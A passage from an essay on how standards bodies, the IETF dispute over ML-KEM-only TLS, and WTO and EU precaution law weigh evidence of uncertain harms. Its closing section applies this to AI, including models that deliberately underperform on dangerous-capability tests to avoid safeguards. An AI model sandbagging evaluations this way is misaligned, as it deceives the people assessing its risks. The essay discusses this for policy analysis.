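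The hardest objection to handle is that a future model might do something nobody has thought of. The objector gives no mechanism, and the committee cannot answer by changing a test. An IETF chair could fairly conclude that there is no technical problem, and W3C's Council would probably find the objection too vague. EU courts similarly do not accept a "purely hypothetical" risk as grounds for precautionary measures.

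A good argument for excluding such objections is that they apply equally to every text, including the one the objector prefers, so they do not help the committee choose. Outside testing could also have consequences nobody has thought of, such as giving more people access to a dangerous model.

But excluding an unknown harm from the discussion does not make it less likely. The worst failure of a new technology may well be one that nobody could have described beforehand. An objector who believes this should probably stop trying to defeat the draft on that ground and instead ask for clauses that would help no matter what went wrong, such as a duty to monitor models after release and report incidents. The objector could also ask for an early review. ISO/IEC allow up to five years before the first scheduled review of a new International Standard, but the committee can choose a shorter period and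 can start a revision at any time.

### Procedure, fairness and values

A member can usually appeal separately over procedure, for example if they never received the draft or think one industry packed the committee. ASTM International hears appeals only on procedure, according to its training slides, *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026). ANSI requires its standards bodies to hear procedural appeals, which can include a complaint that the body did not properly consider a technical issue. The appellant must prove that the decision harmed them.

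Objections about ethics, or about who gains and who pays, are more of a problem for ISO and IEC. Suppose a national body votes against the AI testing standard because only the largest companies could afford the tests, which it considers unfair to everyone else, or because it thinks nobody should build models this powerful, tested or not. These are serious reasons, and people outside the committee may care about them more than about anything technical in the draft. Under the technical-comments rule, the vote might still not be counted.

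The draft also contains value judgements. Someone has to decide how often a model may fail the test and still pass overall, and no measurement can settle how much risk the public should bear. The rule favours national bodies that like the chosen level. They can vote for it without giving a reason, while those that dislike it on moral grounds need a technical comment.

The rule's defenders can reply that committee members have no mandate to settle moral questions. Most of them are there because they know the technology, and legislatures are better placed to decide whether a technology should exist or who should pay for its risks. Accepting any moral or economic reason would also make it easy for a country to block a standard that threatened its industry. And many concerns about fairness can be put in technical terms. A national body worried about neglected groups could point out that the test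 uses only English prompts and so misses failures in other languages.

This reply is convincing for the dimensions of a shipping container, but less so for a safety standard that a law will make binding, because the legislature may have left the committee to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the committee then treats objections to that level of risk as outside its remit, nobody with a mandate has considered them. Some objections also can't be translated into technical language. Translation works for the missing languages, but not for the view that nobody should build the model.

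Other rules allow more kinds of objection. ANSI's review board must refuse to approve a standard if the evidence shows that it is unfair or contrary to the public interest, and the board has a finished text to examine. At ISO and IEC, national bodies can give any kind of reason for their vote on whether to start a project, but the proposer may have supplied only an outline by then. The two national bodies that thought it wrong to certify powerful models could have had their votes counted at that stage. The body worried about the price of the tests would have had more difficulty, because the tests might not have existed yet.

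## Who decides whether an objection has been answered

At ASTM, members vote on whether a committee's reply to an objection is good enough. At the IETF the chairs decide, as do the chairs at ISO and IEC until a draft goes out for its formal vote. An objector who disagrees can usually appeal, but the appeals body may consider only whether the chair was entitled to decide as they did.

### Chairs, voters and appeals bodies

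At ISO and IEC, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition. Opposition is sustained if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it on a substantial issue. The committee's leaders decide case by case whether opposition meets this description. If it doesn't, they record it and carry on with the draft. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record the disagreement and move on.

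This criterion depends heavily on who objects. If every laboratory on a committee thought a proposed AI test unreliable, the chair could hardly deny that they were an important part of the interests concerned. If only one laboratory thought so, the chair could treat its opposition as isolated, even if no other laboratory had tried the test. An IETF chair is not supposed to set aside an objection because only one participant raises it, since a single unanswered technical problem can hold up an IETF draft.

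An objector can challenge an IETF chair's decision in three stages. The first appeal goes to the area director, an engineer who oversees the working groups on a subject such as security. The second goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the area directors, and the third to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The objector can argue that the group did not adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to jeopardise its work.

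A vote is easy to check, since anyone can recount it. But the voters may have written the draft or may compete with the objector, and some never explain their votes. A chair can weigh the arguments instead, but outsiders cannot tell whether the chair did this well unless the chair writes down the reasons.

The 2008 dispute over Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft's Word and Excel, was a hard test of ISO and IEC's appeals system. A draft of about 6,000 pages failed its first vote in 2007. National bodies then met for five days in Geneva to go through roughly a thousand proposed answers to their comments, and settled most of them by written ballot without discussion. The draft passed in March 2008, with 75% of P-members in favour and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. An appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the members of the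 two organisations' technical boards to proceed. None got it, and ISO and IEC published the standard.

An ASTM committee needs a two-thirds vote to dismiss an objection. These four countries, by contrast, had to persuade two-thirds of a board before anyone would examine their complaints, such as the complaint that the Geneva meeting had been too rushed.

### One lock or two

The IETF has had a longer and better documented dispute over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When two computers open a TLS connection, they first agree on a secret key. For years they have usually done this with an elliptic-curve method that a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody is known to have built one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once one exists, so engineers want a replacement well before then.

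The leading replacement is ML-KEM, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as a standard in August 2024 after a public competition lasting several years. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

A hybrid connection uses both methods and combines the results into one key. In its notice approving a general design for hybrids, the IESG described the goal as keeping traffic secure even if someone defeats all but one of the methods. In August 2026 the IETF put three hybrids on its standards track in Kwiatkowski and Stebila (2026), *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*. The disputed draft describes how to use ML-KEM in TLS without a second method.

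The main objectors feared that if somebody broke ML-KEM, anyone who had recorded ML-KEM-only traffic could read all of it, back to the first day of use. A software update would then protect new connections but not the recorded traffic. None of these objectors claimed that anyone had already broken ML-KEM.

In his *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein described an experiment that used SIKE, a post-quantum rival to ML-KEM, to protect tens of millions of TLS connections. Researchers later broke SIKE, and one attack on its larger keys takes 11 seconds. The experiment had kept the elliptic-curve layer, so an attacker without a quantum computer still could not read the traffic. By Bernstein's count, researchers have broken 48% of the 69 schemes that entered the first round of NIST's competition and 36% of those NIST chose for the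 second. These figures probably overstate the risk to ML-KEM, which won the competition, although SIKE had also survived several rounds.

In a later message to the working group, Bernstein (2026) stressed the danger of bugs in new software. He expects that, for years, bugs in post-quantum code will expose more keys than quantum computers will. In his view, a second layer would limit the damage with negligible overhead, because the elliptic-curve code is already there. Two other cryptographers, Tanja Lange and Nadim Kobeissi, also opposed publication. Kobeissi was mainly concerned with how secure a protocol remains when designers combine its parts. Lange warned that readers would take any published IETF document, or RFC, as an endorsement, whatever its label.

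### The case for publishing

Supporters could answer that the option already existed. Software identifies each encryption method by a number called a code point, and the public registry already listed code points for ML-KEM used on its own. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, already included it. Refusing to publish the draft would not remove the method from anyone's machine. Dukhovni (2026) argued in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the draft simply gave people who chose this method a stable specification for using it.

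Other organisations wanted a published document to cite. *WG Last Call* (Salowey, 2026) reports that O-RAN and 3GPP, which write specifications for mobile networks, and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group all supported publication. A presentation of the draft at the IETF also cited users who must follow CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's rules for national security systems. Bernstein replied that the NSA's official documents allow hybrids in some circumstances. He accuses the agency of using its purchasing power to get weaker encryption approved.

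John Mattsson of Ericsson gave a more practical reason during the first last call. Some older network equipment mishandles a connection if the opening message does not fit in one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM adds 800 bytes to that message, which fits, but the most common hybrid adds 1,216 bytes, which may not. Mattsson acknowledged that a hybrid using the smallest version would add only 832 bytes and would also fit, but said this hybrid would take years to reach the software that many networks use. His argument therefore depends on what was available and does not show that a second layer is inherently too large.

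Supporters also expected the elliptic-curve layer to become useless eventually and wanted experience working without it. In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, a consultant's account of the dispute, Ivezic (2026) thinks publishing was defensible but advises keeping hybrids as the default for traffic that must stay secret for a long time. US policy since then suits both sides. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST set elliptic-curve methods to be deprecated after 2030 and confirmed a way for hybrids to pass the government's validation scheme.

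The supporters' main concession was that the registry would mark the hybrid "Recommended: Y" and ML-KEM alone "Recommended: N". N means only that the IETF has made no statement about whether the method is suitable, though people in the debate often read it as "not recommended". The group discussed a stronger marking, D for "discouraged", but did not adopt it. A careful reader can therefore infer from the labels that the IETF prefers the hybrid, but they include no warning against using ML-KEM alone.

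### Adoption and three last calls

On 1 April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether the group should adopt the draft as group work, and on 15 April they declared consensus to do so. Deirdre Connolly, one of the three chairs, had written the draft and recused herself.

Paul Wouters, the area director responsible for the group, reviewed the decision for the IETF (2025) in November. He counted 23 people for adoption, six against, and one who preferred not to adopt the draft but could live with it. He agreed that this was rough consensus but did not rely only on the count. He rejected the claim that leaving out the second layer was a "basic flaw", because nobody knew of a flaw in ML-KEM. He also found it odd to urge people to switch to post-quantum methods immediately while warning that those methods might be fundamentally flawed.

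That last point is weak, because the objectors wanted people to use ML-KEM immediately, together with the older method, which is sensible for a promising scheme that might still fail. Wouters made a stronger point when he noted that the IETF was not phasing out every older method used alone, so a single layer could hardly be unacceptable in principle.

He concluded that the reasons against publication seemed to rest on "personal opinions of risk and trust" that other participants did not share. But nobody can measure the chance that someone will break ML-KEM, so the supporters' confidence was also an opinion about risk. Formally, the supporters needed consensus to publish the draft as an RFC. But once a judge treats an unmeasurable risk as a matter of opinion, the objectors in effect carry the burden of persuasion. They would have had to show a flaw in ML-KEM, and their whole argument was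 that a flaw might appear only later.

A last call is a working group's final chance to comment before it sends a draft forward. The first one on this draft ran from 5 to 26 November 2025. Salowey (2025), one of the chairs, reported that the largest group of participants wanted to publish the text as it stood, but many wanted changes and a "small, but vocal" number wanted no document at all. The chairs found no consensus to publish and asked Connolly to add text on reasons to prefer hybrids.

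The second last call, in February 2026, did not settle the matter either. Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to treat his objection as blocking, and another participant, David Adrian, replied that "Rough consensus is not veto-based." Bernstein counted 22 objectors in this round, but one of them, Muhammad Usama Sardar, later accepted that a new draft had resolved his technical objections.

After the draft was adopted, Nico Williams (2026), who had opposed adopting it, wrote that disagreeing with that decision was not a valid reason to delay publication. This is understandable, since a group that reopened every decision would never finish. But adoption is supposed to mean only that a draft is worth working on, and here it was treated as a reason to finish it.

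The chairs opened the third last call on 24 June 2026. They justified it by pointing to several changes since the second:

- The group had agreed to mark the main hybrid as recommended.
- It had forbidden software to reuse key material across connections, which it had previously only discouraged.
- Kobeissi had updated a formal model of TLS, a mathematical description that a computer can check. The chairs said it supported other evidence that methods like ML-KEM are secure in TLS, and that hybrids stay secure if one component fails.

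The formal model helped the draft less than its place on the list suggests. The finding about hybrids concerns a protection that ML-KEM alone lacks, and Kobeissi still opposed publication.

This time the chairs asked only whether the group should publish a document on ML-KEM alone, and said they would drop the draft if there was no rough consensus. They also asked people not to discuss it further, because most of the arguments had come up many times. Bernstein objected that IETF rules require groups to resolve disagreements through open discussion. He had complained in January that each new last call wrongly forced dissenters to repeat themselves.

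He had a point, because an objection at the IETF is supposed to stand whether or not anyone repeats it. A new call should therefore ask what has changed and whether the old problems remain. Asking everyone to state their position makes it look more like an election. But promising to drop the draft if the call failed was fairer to the objectors than another open-ended round would have been.

### "Roughly 7/10"

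On 19 July 2026 Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. According to Ivezic, Salowey wrote that more people supported publication than opposed it, but that numbers alone did not settle the matter. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had taken part before the dispute or had shown relevant expertise.

The chairs have a good reason to look at such a group, because a public campaign could flood a call with people who know little about the draft. But the result depends on which people they count as experts, and several of the strongest opponents were well-known cryptographers.

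Hours later, Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method behind the judgement. She was one of the 22 objectors on Bernstein's February list. Salowey replied the next day that the messages were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs did "not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

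The refusal is easier to defend than it first appears, because a list of experts would have started a quarrel about each name, and a published weighting would have turned a judgement about arguments into a vote. But the chairs themselves had brought up a fraction, and Wouters had shown in November that a reviewer could list every participant's position and explain how he weighed each argument. Without publishing anyone's weight, the chairs could have explained why they thought each main objection had been answered, and the objectors would have learned more from this than from the missing numbers.

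The choice of judge can also change the outcome. If the other three in ten all opposed the draft, the same split would be just enough to set an objection aside in an ASTM vote, but the draft would fail an ISO or IEC enquiry vote because more than a quarter of the votes would be negative.

The chairs kept responding to objections that they could meet with new wording. Jacob Appelbaum had pointed out that the method can reveal raw output from one computer's random-number generator to the other, which is dangerous if someone has tampered with the generator. The next version, posted on 20 July, added a warning about this and the official definition of N. But no new wording could satisfy people who wanted a second layer in every connection.

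Salowey requested publication on 28 July (IETF, 2026). The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. On 12 August Melnikov (2026), reviewing for the security directorate, which checks drafts for the area directors, rated the document ready. He explained in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review* that he was not a cryptographer and could not judge ML-KEM's security, and that judging consensus was not his job. He had no concerns because the document was informational and carried the N marking, so he was relying on the label to answer the objection.

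The IESG said it planned to decide within a few weeks, but it is unclear whether the IESG has since approved the draft. The IESG's *Document Action* (2026) of 8 July had approved a parallel document on ML-DSA, a lattice scheme for digital signatures, despite similar objections from Bernstein.

### The appeals

Bernstein challenged the adoption decision on the day the chairs announced it, and it took him more than six months to get a ruling on whether there had been consensus.

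| Appeal on adoption | Body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | IESG | Denied on 1 October, with no ruling on consensus |
| 15 October 2025 | IESG | Question of consensus sent to the area director on 31 October. He agreed with the chairs the next day |
| 16 January 2026 | IESG | Adoption left in place |
| 24 April 2026 | IAB | Denied on 30 June, with a criticism of the area director's account |

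The first appeal was almost entirely about form. Wouters had refused to process the original complaint, partly because a passage in it rejected the rights participants normally give the IETF over their contributions. The IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) held that he was entitled to refuse and told Bernstein to file again. The IESG (2025) then recognised that nobody had yet ruled on the main question, and asked Wouters to answer it.

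The record partly supports both sides. Bernstein could have removed the disputed passage in June and probably saved months. But the IESG gave the question to the same area director who had refused his complaint and had already commented on its substance in April. A ruling from someone else would have been more convincing, even with the same result.

When the IAB denied the April 2026 appeal, it noted that the area director's first description of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record", though a more precise account had followed. After objectors began quoting the criticism, the IAB clarified that it had found only that the chairs' decision was not outside the discretion IETF rules give them. It had not found bad faith or decided that there was no consensus. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Wouters, 2026) reproduces the clarification.

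The IAB's ruling does not settle whether the chairs were right about the consensus or address whether ML-KEM is safe on its own. An appeals body that reconsidered every judgement from scratch would replace the chairs' judgement with that of people who knew the discussion less well. But deference works only if whoever decides first gives reasons that others can examine, which makes the chairs' silence about the 7/10 figure more serious.

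The appeals did not stop the work either. The group held two last calls during the appeals and opened a third six days before the IAB ruled. In June 2026 Bernstein appealed against the ML-DSA document on the IETF's other ground, a serious technical mistake. The IESG approved the document 11 days later.

### New findings about lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that one of its AI models had found. As The Record (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, and its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem.

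In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, and still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods. The *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, published on 3 December, said that NIST remained confident in its standards (NIST, 2026).

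A significant new attack on structured lattices appeared within months of the third last call, which supports the objectors' view that cryptographers do not yet know everything important about these schemes. Supporters can reply that ML-KEM survived and that three of the four papers make some lattice systems look safer.

The attack also gives the objectors weak support because it needs a quantum computer. A machine powerful enough to run it against real keys could probably break elliptic curves too, so a hybrid's elliptic-curve layer would not stop that attacker. That layer helps against software bugs and against mathematical attacks that run on ordinary computers, like the one on SIKE.

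That same week US officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum methods because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's lattice work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). If they turn out to weaken elliptic curves, the elliptic-curve layer in a hybrid will add less protection than the objectors thought. But the need for speed is not by itself a reason to use ML-KEM alone, because hybrids are already widely deployed.

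The chairs knew none of this in July, so it cannot show whether they judged the objections well on the evidence they had. If somebody later finds an attack on ML-KEM that ordinary computers can run, the IETF could change the marking from N to D. That would warn new users, but an eavesdropper could still read any ML-KEM-only traffic already recorded.

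## How much evidence of a possible harm the law requires

The IETF has no rule on how much evidence of a future attack on ML-KEM the objectors needed before their worry counted as more than an opinion. Trade law and EU law have such rules because governments often restrict a product before scientists agree that it is dangerous. Sellers then challenge the restriction, and judges have had to decide how much evidence is enough.

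The default in a trade dispute is the opposite of that in a standards committee, because a government has already adopted its safety measure, which normally stays in force while another country challenges it. The government is like the proposer of a rule, and the complaining country is like the objector, usually acting on behalf of exporters who want to sell the product.

### Three ways to justify a food safety measure

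The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Under the general duty in Article 2.2, a government may apply such a rule only as far as necessary to protect life or health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". How a government meets this duty depends on whether an international standard exists. For food safety, the international standard is usually a Codex standard.

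Suppose Codex allows 10 micrograms of a veterinary drug per kilogram of beef. If a country adopts the same limit, then under Article 3.2 its measure counts as necessary to protect health and a WTO panel presumes it lawful. An exporting country can still challenge the limit, but it has to overcome the presumption.

Article 3.3 allows a country to set a limit of 1 microgram if it has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection. In both cases Article 5.1 requires it to base the limit on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances". The country can rely on an assessment from another country or an international organisation instead of carrying out its own.

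If too little evidence exists to assess the drug, Article 5.7 lets the country set a provisional limit based on the pertinent information available. The country must then look for the missing evidence and review the limit within a reasonable time. This duty falls on the country even when the drug's manufacturer is better placed to do the research.

A government that wants to keep its provisional measure may have little reason to look hard for more evidence. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, argues that if a country was entitled to act provisionally but then refuses to do the research, its refusal breaches the agreement but the measure itself does not. On this view, a court should order the country to do the research before ordering it to lift the measure.

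### Who had to go first in EC-Hormones

The agreement has no explicit rule on who must prove that a measure meets these conditions. The question came up when the United States and Canada challenged an EU ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. Codex had standards for five of the six. The EU, which then took part in the WTO as the European Communities, wanted no residues from hormones used to promote growth.

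The panel that first heard the case put the burden of proof on the EU, partly because of the presumption in Article 3.2. It reasoned that if a measure that follows an international standard is presumed lawful, a government that departs from the standard must justify doing so.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that countries that depart from a standard do not bear an extra burden of proof just because countries that follow it get a presumption in their favor. A presumption that applies when some fact is present does not create the opposite presumption when the fact is absent. Under the American black lung rules, for example, a miner with nine years underground is not presumed to have gotten his disease from the mines, but nobody presumes that he didn't. The Appellate Body added that the extra burden would often amount to a penalty, although the agreement gives countries the right to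 choose a higher level of protection.

It set out the correct order for each article in dispute:

1. The complaining country presents evidence and arguments that the measure breaks the article. These must be strong enough that the panel would have to rule for it if the other side made no effective reply, which lawyers call a prima facie case.
2. Only then does the defending country have to produce evidence and arguments in reply.
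3. The panel assesses the facts objectively. It neither repeats the government's scientific work from scratch nor simply defers to it.

The burden that shifts between the countries here is mostly the burden of production. Kim writes in *Burden of Proof and the Prima Facie Case* that if the evidence is tied at the end, the panel gives the benefit of the doubt to the party that discharged its burden. This rule is clear enough if the complaining country never made its case, but it is less helpful when both sides have produced respectable evidence, which is when a tie is most likely.

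The ban failed despite the correction. In a footnote, the Appellate Body found that the United States and Canada had made a prima facie case on the five hormones with Codex standards, although the panel had not required one. Most of the scientific reports the EU cited had hurt its case by concluding that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

### What a risk assessment has to support

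The Appellate Body's reading favored cautious governments in some ways. The panel had treated risk as a matter of probability, but the Appellate Body replied that the agreement refers to the "potential" for harm, which means only that harm is possible. The risk need not reach any minimum size. The assessment must "reasonably support" the measure, but it need not express the majority view among scientists, and a government may sometimes act on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources.

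A risk also doesn't have to be measurable in a laboratory. The EU had argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel had excluded this kind of risk in principle, but the Appellate Body disagreed because people eat meat from real farms, where farmers may not follow good practice. The EU's argument still failed because it had submitted no proper assessment of how often misuse happened or what harm it did.

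The law also sets a minimum for this evidence. Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anybody, so if this "theoretical uncertainty" were enough, a government could ban anything. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that such uncertainty is not a risk that a government can assess under Article 5.1.

Most of the EU's remaining evidence failed because it was too general. Studies by the International Agency for Research on Cancer showed that hormones of this type posed some risk of cancer, but they had not examined residues in meat from treated cattle. George Lucier, one of the panel's scientific advisers, gave a more specific estimate that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens to promote growth. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 cancers in the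 EU, though it applied an estimate about women to the whole population to get this number. It still held that Lucier's opinion could not outweigh the other reports, because he had not based it on his own research on hormone residues in meat.

The sixth hormone, MGA, is the most troubling part of the case. Codex had no standard for it, and the panel had almost no evidence about it. The United States and Canada declined to submit any assessment because the material they knew of was proprietary and confidential. The EU relied on studies of progesterone, whose effects MGA mimics, but they did not show how closely the two were related or what MGA residues do to people. The ban on MGA therefore failed for lack of a risk assessment, while those who wanted to sell the product held evidence that might have settled the question.

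Article 5.7 allows provisional measures when evidence is insufficient, but the EU told the panel explicitly that it was not relying on that article. It argued instead that the precautionary principle had become part of general international law. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had. It accepted that panels should remember that responsible governments tend to be cautious where harm could be irreversible, but held that the principle does not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. A government that wants to act before it has an assessment must use Article 5.7 and meet its conditions.

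The Appellate Body ruled on the hormones dispute again in 2008. In the EU's reading of the ruling, summarised in WTO (2008), panels should ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable science support a risk assessment, and should not choose the best science themselves. On the same reading, new evidence that casts doubt on older assessments can create the kind of uncertainty that Article 5.7 covers. The EU also complained that the panel had repeated errors about the burden of proof that the Appellate Body had corrected ten years earlier. This is only one party's account, but it suggests that the order of proof is hard to apply in practice.

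### Two votes on ractopamine

Because a Codex standard matters so much in these disputes, countries fight over whether Codex should adopt one. They fought over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted Codex to set a limit for residues in meat, while the EU, China, Russia and India opposed the drug. An independent expert committee had found that residues at the proposed limits would not affect human health. In 2011 Codex still could not reach consensus, and USTR, the US trade negotiator's office, complained that politics was interfering with a scientific decision.

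In July 2012 Codex adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one country had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied. With 50.7% in favour and 49.3% against, the limits would have failed both of ISO's tests for an International Standard by a wide margin.

Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that a Codex limit makes it easier for exporting countries to challenge bans on the drug. The exporting country can point to an international standard and the expert assessment behind it, and the importing country then has to explain why its own assessment supports something stricter. The limit does not formally shift the burden of proof to the importing country, because under EC-Hormones the exporting country must still make a prima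 facie case. A country that had adopted the Codex limit would have had the presumption in its favor.

The expert assessment of ractopamine was the same before and after the vote, but a country with a ban was departing from an international standard only after it. In conclusions reprinted by 3tres3 (2012), a pig industry news site, EU ministers regretted that Codex had adopted the limits by a majority of "merely two votes". Their objection was reasonable, because a panel would naturally take an international standard as a sign that experts and governments broadly agree, and governments did not agree on ractopamine. Supporters of the limits could reply that requiring consensus would have let a minority block a limit indefinitely, whatever the experts found.

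The EU did not change its policy. eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the EU would go on banning meat from countries that use the drug. An importing country can therefore ignore a Codex standard, but doing so weakens its position if someone brings a case against it.

### The Commission's guidelines on precaution

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is guidance on when the Commission would act on uncertain evidence, and it did not change any law. Anyone invoking the principle must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and carry out as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. The principle applies if the evidence is still too thin, inconclusive or imprecise to determine the risk with enough certainty.

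Assessors should attempt four steps: identify the hazard, work out how severe its effects are and at what dose, estimate who will be exposed, and combine the results into an overall picture of the risk. If they cannot finish a step, they should report where they got stuck. Whether to act is then a political decision, and the response may be a research programme or a public warning instead of a ban.

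Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with how similar risks are treated, open to review, and supported by an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. It should also be able to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission distinguished between two kinds of product in deciding who must prove safety or danger. Drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so the law treats them as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show they are safe. For products that need no approval, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. A particular precautionary measure can move that burden to the producer, manufacturer or importer, but the Commission wrote that "this cannot be made a general rule".

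The precautionary principle permits a government to act under uncertainty. Most experts do not think the principle itself calls for bans or for reversing the burden of proof, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015). Requiring the developer to prove safety takes a separate decision, usually in legislation. The EU made that decision for industrial chemicals in its REACH regulation.

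### Pfizer and the "purely hypothetical" risk

EU judges applied these ideas in 2002 in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. Doctors used closely related antibiotics, and the fear was that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1998 the Council of the EU withdrew permission to use virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the decision.

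The evidence was mixed. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark banned virginiamycin first, though it admitted that its doctors did not yet use the related drugs and that there was no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found that Denmark's data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new.

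The Court upheld the ban. The EU institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious its effects would be. But they could not take a "purely hypothetical" approach to the risk, based on "mere conjecture" that nobody had scientifically verified. They needed a scientific assessment that was as thorough as the circumstances allowed and contained enough evidence to conclude that the product posed a risk. Waiting until resistance had harmed patients would have defeated the purpose of precaution, particularly since resistance is virtually irreversible once it spreads.

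The institutions could also disagree with their own scientific committee, because its members had no democratic mandate to decide how much risk society should accept. But they had to give reasons of a scientific quality at least equal to the committee's. Segnana thinks this is the right division of labour. It makes the institutions' decisions hard for a company like Pfizer to challenge, since the Court checked only for manifest error and would not choose between two defensible scientific views.

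In a companion case about another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, the Commission had not consulted the committee about that drug. It relied on the committee's opinions on the other antibiotics and on general reports about resistance, and the EU's own court accepted this. For the hormone MGA, by contrast, the Appellate Body would not let the EU argue from a related hormone.

In later EU cases, challengers have often argued instead that the authorities were not cautious enough. In 2007 Sweden persuaded the same court to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. In *Blaise* (2019), activists who had damaged containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide law was too lax to satisfy the precautionary principle, but the Court of Justice upheld the law. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the principle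 as a limit on the institutions' discretion. In *Pfizer* it had justified using that discretion. These cases may add a duty to be careful, but they concern products that need approval before sale, and they do not allow authorities to restrict a product on conjecture.

### A ladder of evidence

Put together, the WTO and EU rules form a rough ladder with three rungs.

| Evidence | WTO food safety rules | EU law |
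|---|---|---|
| Conjecture: no scientific support beyond the fact that nobody can rule the harm out | No measure | No measure |
| Plausible risk: scientific grounds for concern, but too little evidence for a full assessment | Provisional measure, with a duty to do research and review it | Precautionary measure, which must be proportionate and open to review |
| Demonstrated risk: an assessment of the specific danger that reasonably supports the measure | Lasting measure, even if stricter than the international standard | Ordinary safety measure |

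The highest level of evidence requires a demonstrated risk, not a demonstrated injury. For example, an assessment can show that a standing bridge may collapse. The severity of a possible harm affects how much an authority may do about it, but a conjecture about a severe harm still ranks at the lowest level of evidence. Some philosophical versions of the precautionary principle give severity more weight.

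The ladder can be tried on three harms that people fear from AI, although the SPS Agreement does not cover AI models and the Commission wrote its guidelines with health and the environment in mind.

**Fraud with cloned voices.** Criminals already use AI to imitate a relative or a company director and ask for money, so this harm belongs on the top rung. The dispute is over which measures it supports. If a committee used it to justify outside testing of every new model before release, a developer could object that the evidence is relevant but too general, the same argument that defeated the EU's cancer studies. Someone would need to assess whether this kind of model adds to the fraud that existing tools make possible, and whether the test would catch it. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that rules for specific applications suit generative AI better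 than general rules derived from the precautionary principle. A rule for banks or telephone companies would match this evidence more closely. But one model can serve thousands of applications, and a regulator that waits for evidence about each of them will always act too late.

A model might deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, so that its developer releases it with too few safeguards. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, often by giving the model a reason to underperform, but there is no well-established case of it causing serious harm outside experiments. That puts it on the middle rung, roughly where antibiotic resistance stood after the rat study. Sceptics can object that the experiments are artificial and that nobody knows how often a model would do this unprompted. In the Commission's terms, researchers have identified the hazard but cannot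 yet estimate the exposure. The lack of well-established cases is weaker evidence of safety than usual, because a model that successfully hid its abilities would look safe.

A developer might add that the experiments used somebody else's model, or an older one. That could be a good defence under the reasoning about MGA, but probably not under the EU court's reasoning about bacitracin zinc. The EU court's approach seems better suited to AI, because developers replace models so often that a regulator who needed separate evidence for each one might never finish an assessment in time.

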